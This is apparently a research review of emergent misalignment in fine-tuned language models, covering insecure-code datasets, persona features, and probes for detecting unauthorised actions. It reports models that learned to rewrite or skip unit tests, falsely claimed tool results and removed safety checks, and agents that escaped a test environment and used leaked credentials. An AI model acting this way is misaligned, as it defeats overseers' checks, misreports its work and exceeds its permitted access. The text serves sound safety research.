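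Two control datasets help to explain the result:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

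The insecure and educational datasets contain the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference in results. The datasets differ in whether the user wanted that code. Betley and colleagues suggested that an explicit request explains the code without implying that the assistant has malicious intentions.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a related explanation based on how surprising the code is. Suppose a model gives an insecure line, treated here as a single token, a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 60% after a request for insecure code. Standard training pushes up the score of the right token by an amount proportional to

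1 − probability of the token

This is 0.99 for the ordinary request and 0.40 for the explicit one, so training on the ordinary requests has to change the model more. One way to make insecure code more likely everywhere is to make the assistant generally more harmful.

To test the idea, they added a system prompt to the insecure examples during training and removed it afterwards. A prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil greatly reduced misalignment, as did one saying that its code often has a subtle error. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols, so the effect depends on the meaning of the added text.

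This is good evidence that what a model learns from code depends on the request that came with it, but weaker evidence that the model represents a purpose. The model only needs to assign a higher probability to insecure code after someone has asked for it, which requires processing the request but may not require a separate representation of why the person wants the code. The experiments also measured only behaviour, so they don't show where in the model such a representation might be.

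Another result from Tan and colleagues complicates the explanation. A model they trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became broadly misaligned. They suggest that the model still perceives malign intent in these answers. That is possible, but if even odd tastes in music count as evidence of malice, it is hard to say what result would contradict the explanation.

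### What the legitimate request leaves behind

Models trained on the educational control dataset can still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles their training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they put the questions into a prompt about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either kind of prompt. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the classroom prompt.

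A legitimate request can prevent misalignment from spreading to ordinary conversations, though some may still appear in response to similar requests. The classroom prompt even said the answer would not intentionally contain errors, which suggests the model was responding more to familiar features of the prompt than to what the user wanted.

Mixing in harmless data had a similar effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on combinations of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%.

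This matters for coding agents because most of what they read looks like code. A developer who tests an agent only with ordinary questions could miss misalignment that appears once it starts work. However, the models in these experiments answered questions rather than using tools, and the researchers had trained them on small, artificial datasets.

### Persona features

To see what changes inside a model when this happens, researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. All of these datasets produced broad misalignment. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on hidden states from the middle layer of GPT-4o and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

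1. They recorded how strongly each feature was active on 44 test questions in both versions of the model.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate to see whether it became misaligned.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether they improved.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" examines the ten features with the strongest effects and the texts that activated them. It calls the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature because it responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models give fewer.

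Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the characters who would write such code, along with their other habits. The steering results support this account because they show that the features affect behaviour. However, the researchers had to limit the steering strength to keep the answers coherent.

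The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the result is less impressive because the researchers had used many of the same models to rank the features. Tests on datasets that mixed good and bad examples were more useful. The feature's activity rose when as few as 5% of the examples were bad, although misalignment did not appear on the test questions until bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

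Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. The findings of Dubiński and colleagues suggest another explanation: some of these models may already have been misaligned on prompts resembling their training data, which the test questions did not include. The two studies used different mixtures, however, since Wang and colleagues combined insecure code with secure code. Running both kinds of test on the same models would help decide between the two explanations.

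How well further training on good examples appears to work also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code for just 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its answers to ordinary questions were almost never misaligned, but with the coding prompt the rate was about ten times higher, though still low at 0.41%.

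A persona feature represents the kind of character the model writes as, not what the user wants, so the same feature could be active whether the user wanted `None` or an error. It may still affect whether the model acts on a user's wish that the model represents, which some of Kwon's models failed to do. A researcher could test the link to intent by measuring the toxic persona feature after training on the educational dataset. If an explicit request makes the assistant seem less malicious, the feature should rise less than it does after training on the same code without the request. It might rise again in the classroom prompt.

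### Models trained to cheat on tests

Wang and colleagues also examined two models that had learned to cheat on unit tests. The first was GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on 6,000 programs that changed tests, skipped them or hard-coded the answers. The second was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, because the grading program did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, this model cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

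Neither cheating model gave any misaligned answers on the main set of questions. Both were more likely than their comparison models to claim results from tools they did not have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o version than in the comparison model, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice. The researchers repeated their search and found one feature associated with deception and another with descriptions of crimes. Steering the original GPT-4o with either one raised its scores on the tests for making false claims about tools, removing safety checks and inventing facts.

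This is evidence from inside the model about the effects of learning to cheat. The researchers measured the features on other questions, so the results don't show what a model represents while it is cheating. They did not test whether the hidden states contained the user's wish for a working program when the model edited a test. These measurements therefore can't distinguish a model that represents that wish and ignores it from one that represents passing the tests as what the user wants.

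Anthropic has studied the same problem in its own training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others (2025) found that models that had learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed this misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. As with the educational requests, permission changed what the model learned from the same behaviour.

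### Writing that an action is unauthorised

In 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the agents' reasoning that OpenAI published afterwards. One agent noted that using leaked credentials was possibly unauthorised, then continued because doing so could help achieve the goal. According to the post, independent investigators from METR and Redwood found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task's scope, but rarely stopped for that reason.

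The post argues that saying the agent knew it lacked permission and went ahead anyway describes the behaviour well but claims more about the model's internals than the reasoning establishes. It draws on experiments with a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. Probes recovered the digits and carries from the transformer's hidden states almost perfectly, but some of the mechanisms that seemed to explain its answers failed when they were tested on new data. If this can happen with addition, an explanation of why an agent crossed a boundary needs at least as much testing.

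For a claim about authorisation, the post asks whether some internal representation predicts that an agent will stop, whether it survives changes in wording, task and model, and whether changing it makes the agent more or less likely to act. A researcher could start with harmless tasks and vary permission separately from how risky the action looks:

| | Low-risk action | High-risk action |
|---|---|---|
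| Permitted | "The tests are out of date, so change them." | "The database is a copy, so clear it if you need to." |
| Not permitted | "The tests are right, so change only the code." | "The database is live, so clear only the cache." |

After the instruction, every session in a column would contain the same files and error messages. The researcher would read the hidden state just before the agent chooses its next action. A probe trained on the instructions about tests should also work on those about databases. If it instead gives high scores to everything involving a database, it is probably detecting risk.

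She would then check whether the probe predicts what the agent does, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the agent's written reasoning. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the reasoning alone nearly always showed that the cheating models had recognised the conflict. A probe that provides no information beyond the written reasoning would be useful mainly when that reasoning is missing or misleading.

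Finally, she would steer along the probe's direction. Steering towards "not permitted" should stop the agent from changing the tests when it otherwise would. Steering the opposite way should make it willing to change them, since it would then treat the action as allowed. She would also need to steer along random directions as a control. She should run all of this in an environment isolated from real systems.

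### What outsiders can check

GPT-4o's weights are private, so anyone outside OpenAI who wants to repeat the work on persona features can't read the model's hidden states or add directions to them.

| Evidence | What outsiders can repeat | What they need the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | The training and questions, if OpenAI allows the fine-tuning | Hidden states before and after training |
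| Persona features in GPT-4o | The behaviour, using similar training data | The feature measurements and steering |
| Misalignment after cheating in Anthropic's training | Similar experiments on open models | The original models and training environments |
| Agents writing that an action was unauthorised | An analysis of the published reasoning | Full transcripts and hidden states |

Researchers may need the developer's cooperation even to reproduce the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its public interface, but the company gave them access without the usual safety filters. They have published their code and repeated part of the work on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

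Open models offer the best chance to check the internal results independently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, who found a direction for misalignment in an open model by subtracting average hidden states. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned.

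That supports the general claim that a direction can control this behaviour, and it didn't require a sparse autoencoder. It can't confirm that the features OpenAI found in GPT-4o are named accurately. To test the names, an outside group could write new prompts and predict which ones should activate each feature. OpenAI could then run the prompts through the unchanged autoencoder and publish every score. The same arrangement would work for a probe that a developer claims can detect unauthorised actions, provided the outside group also sees the cases the probe misses.
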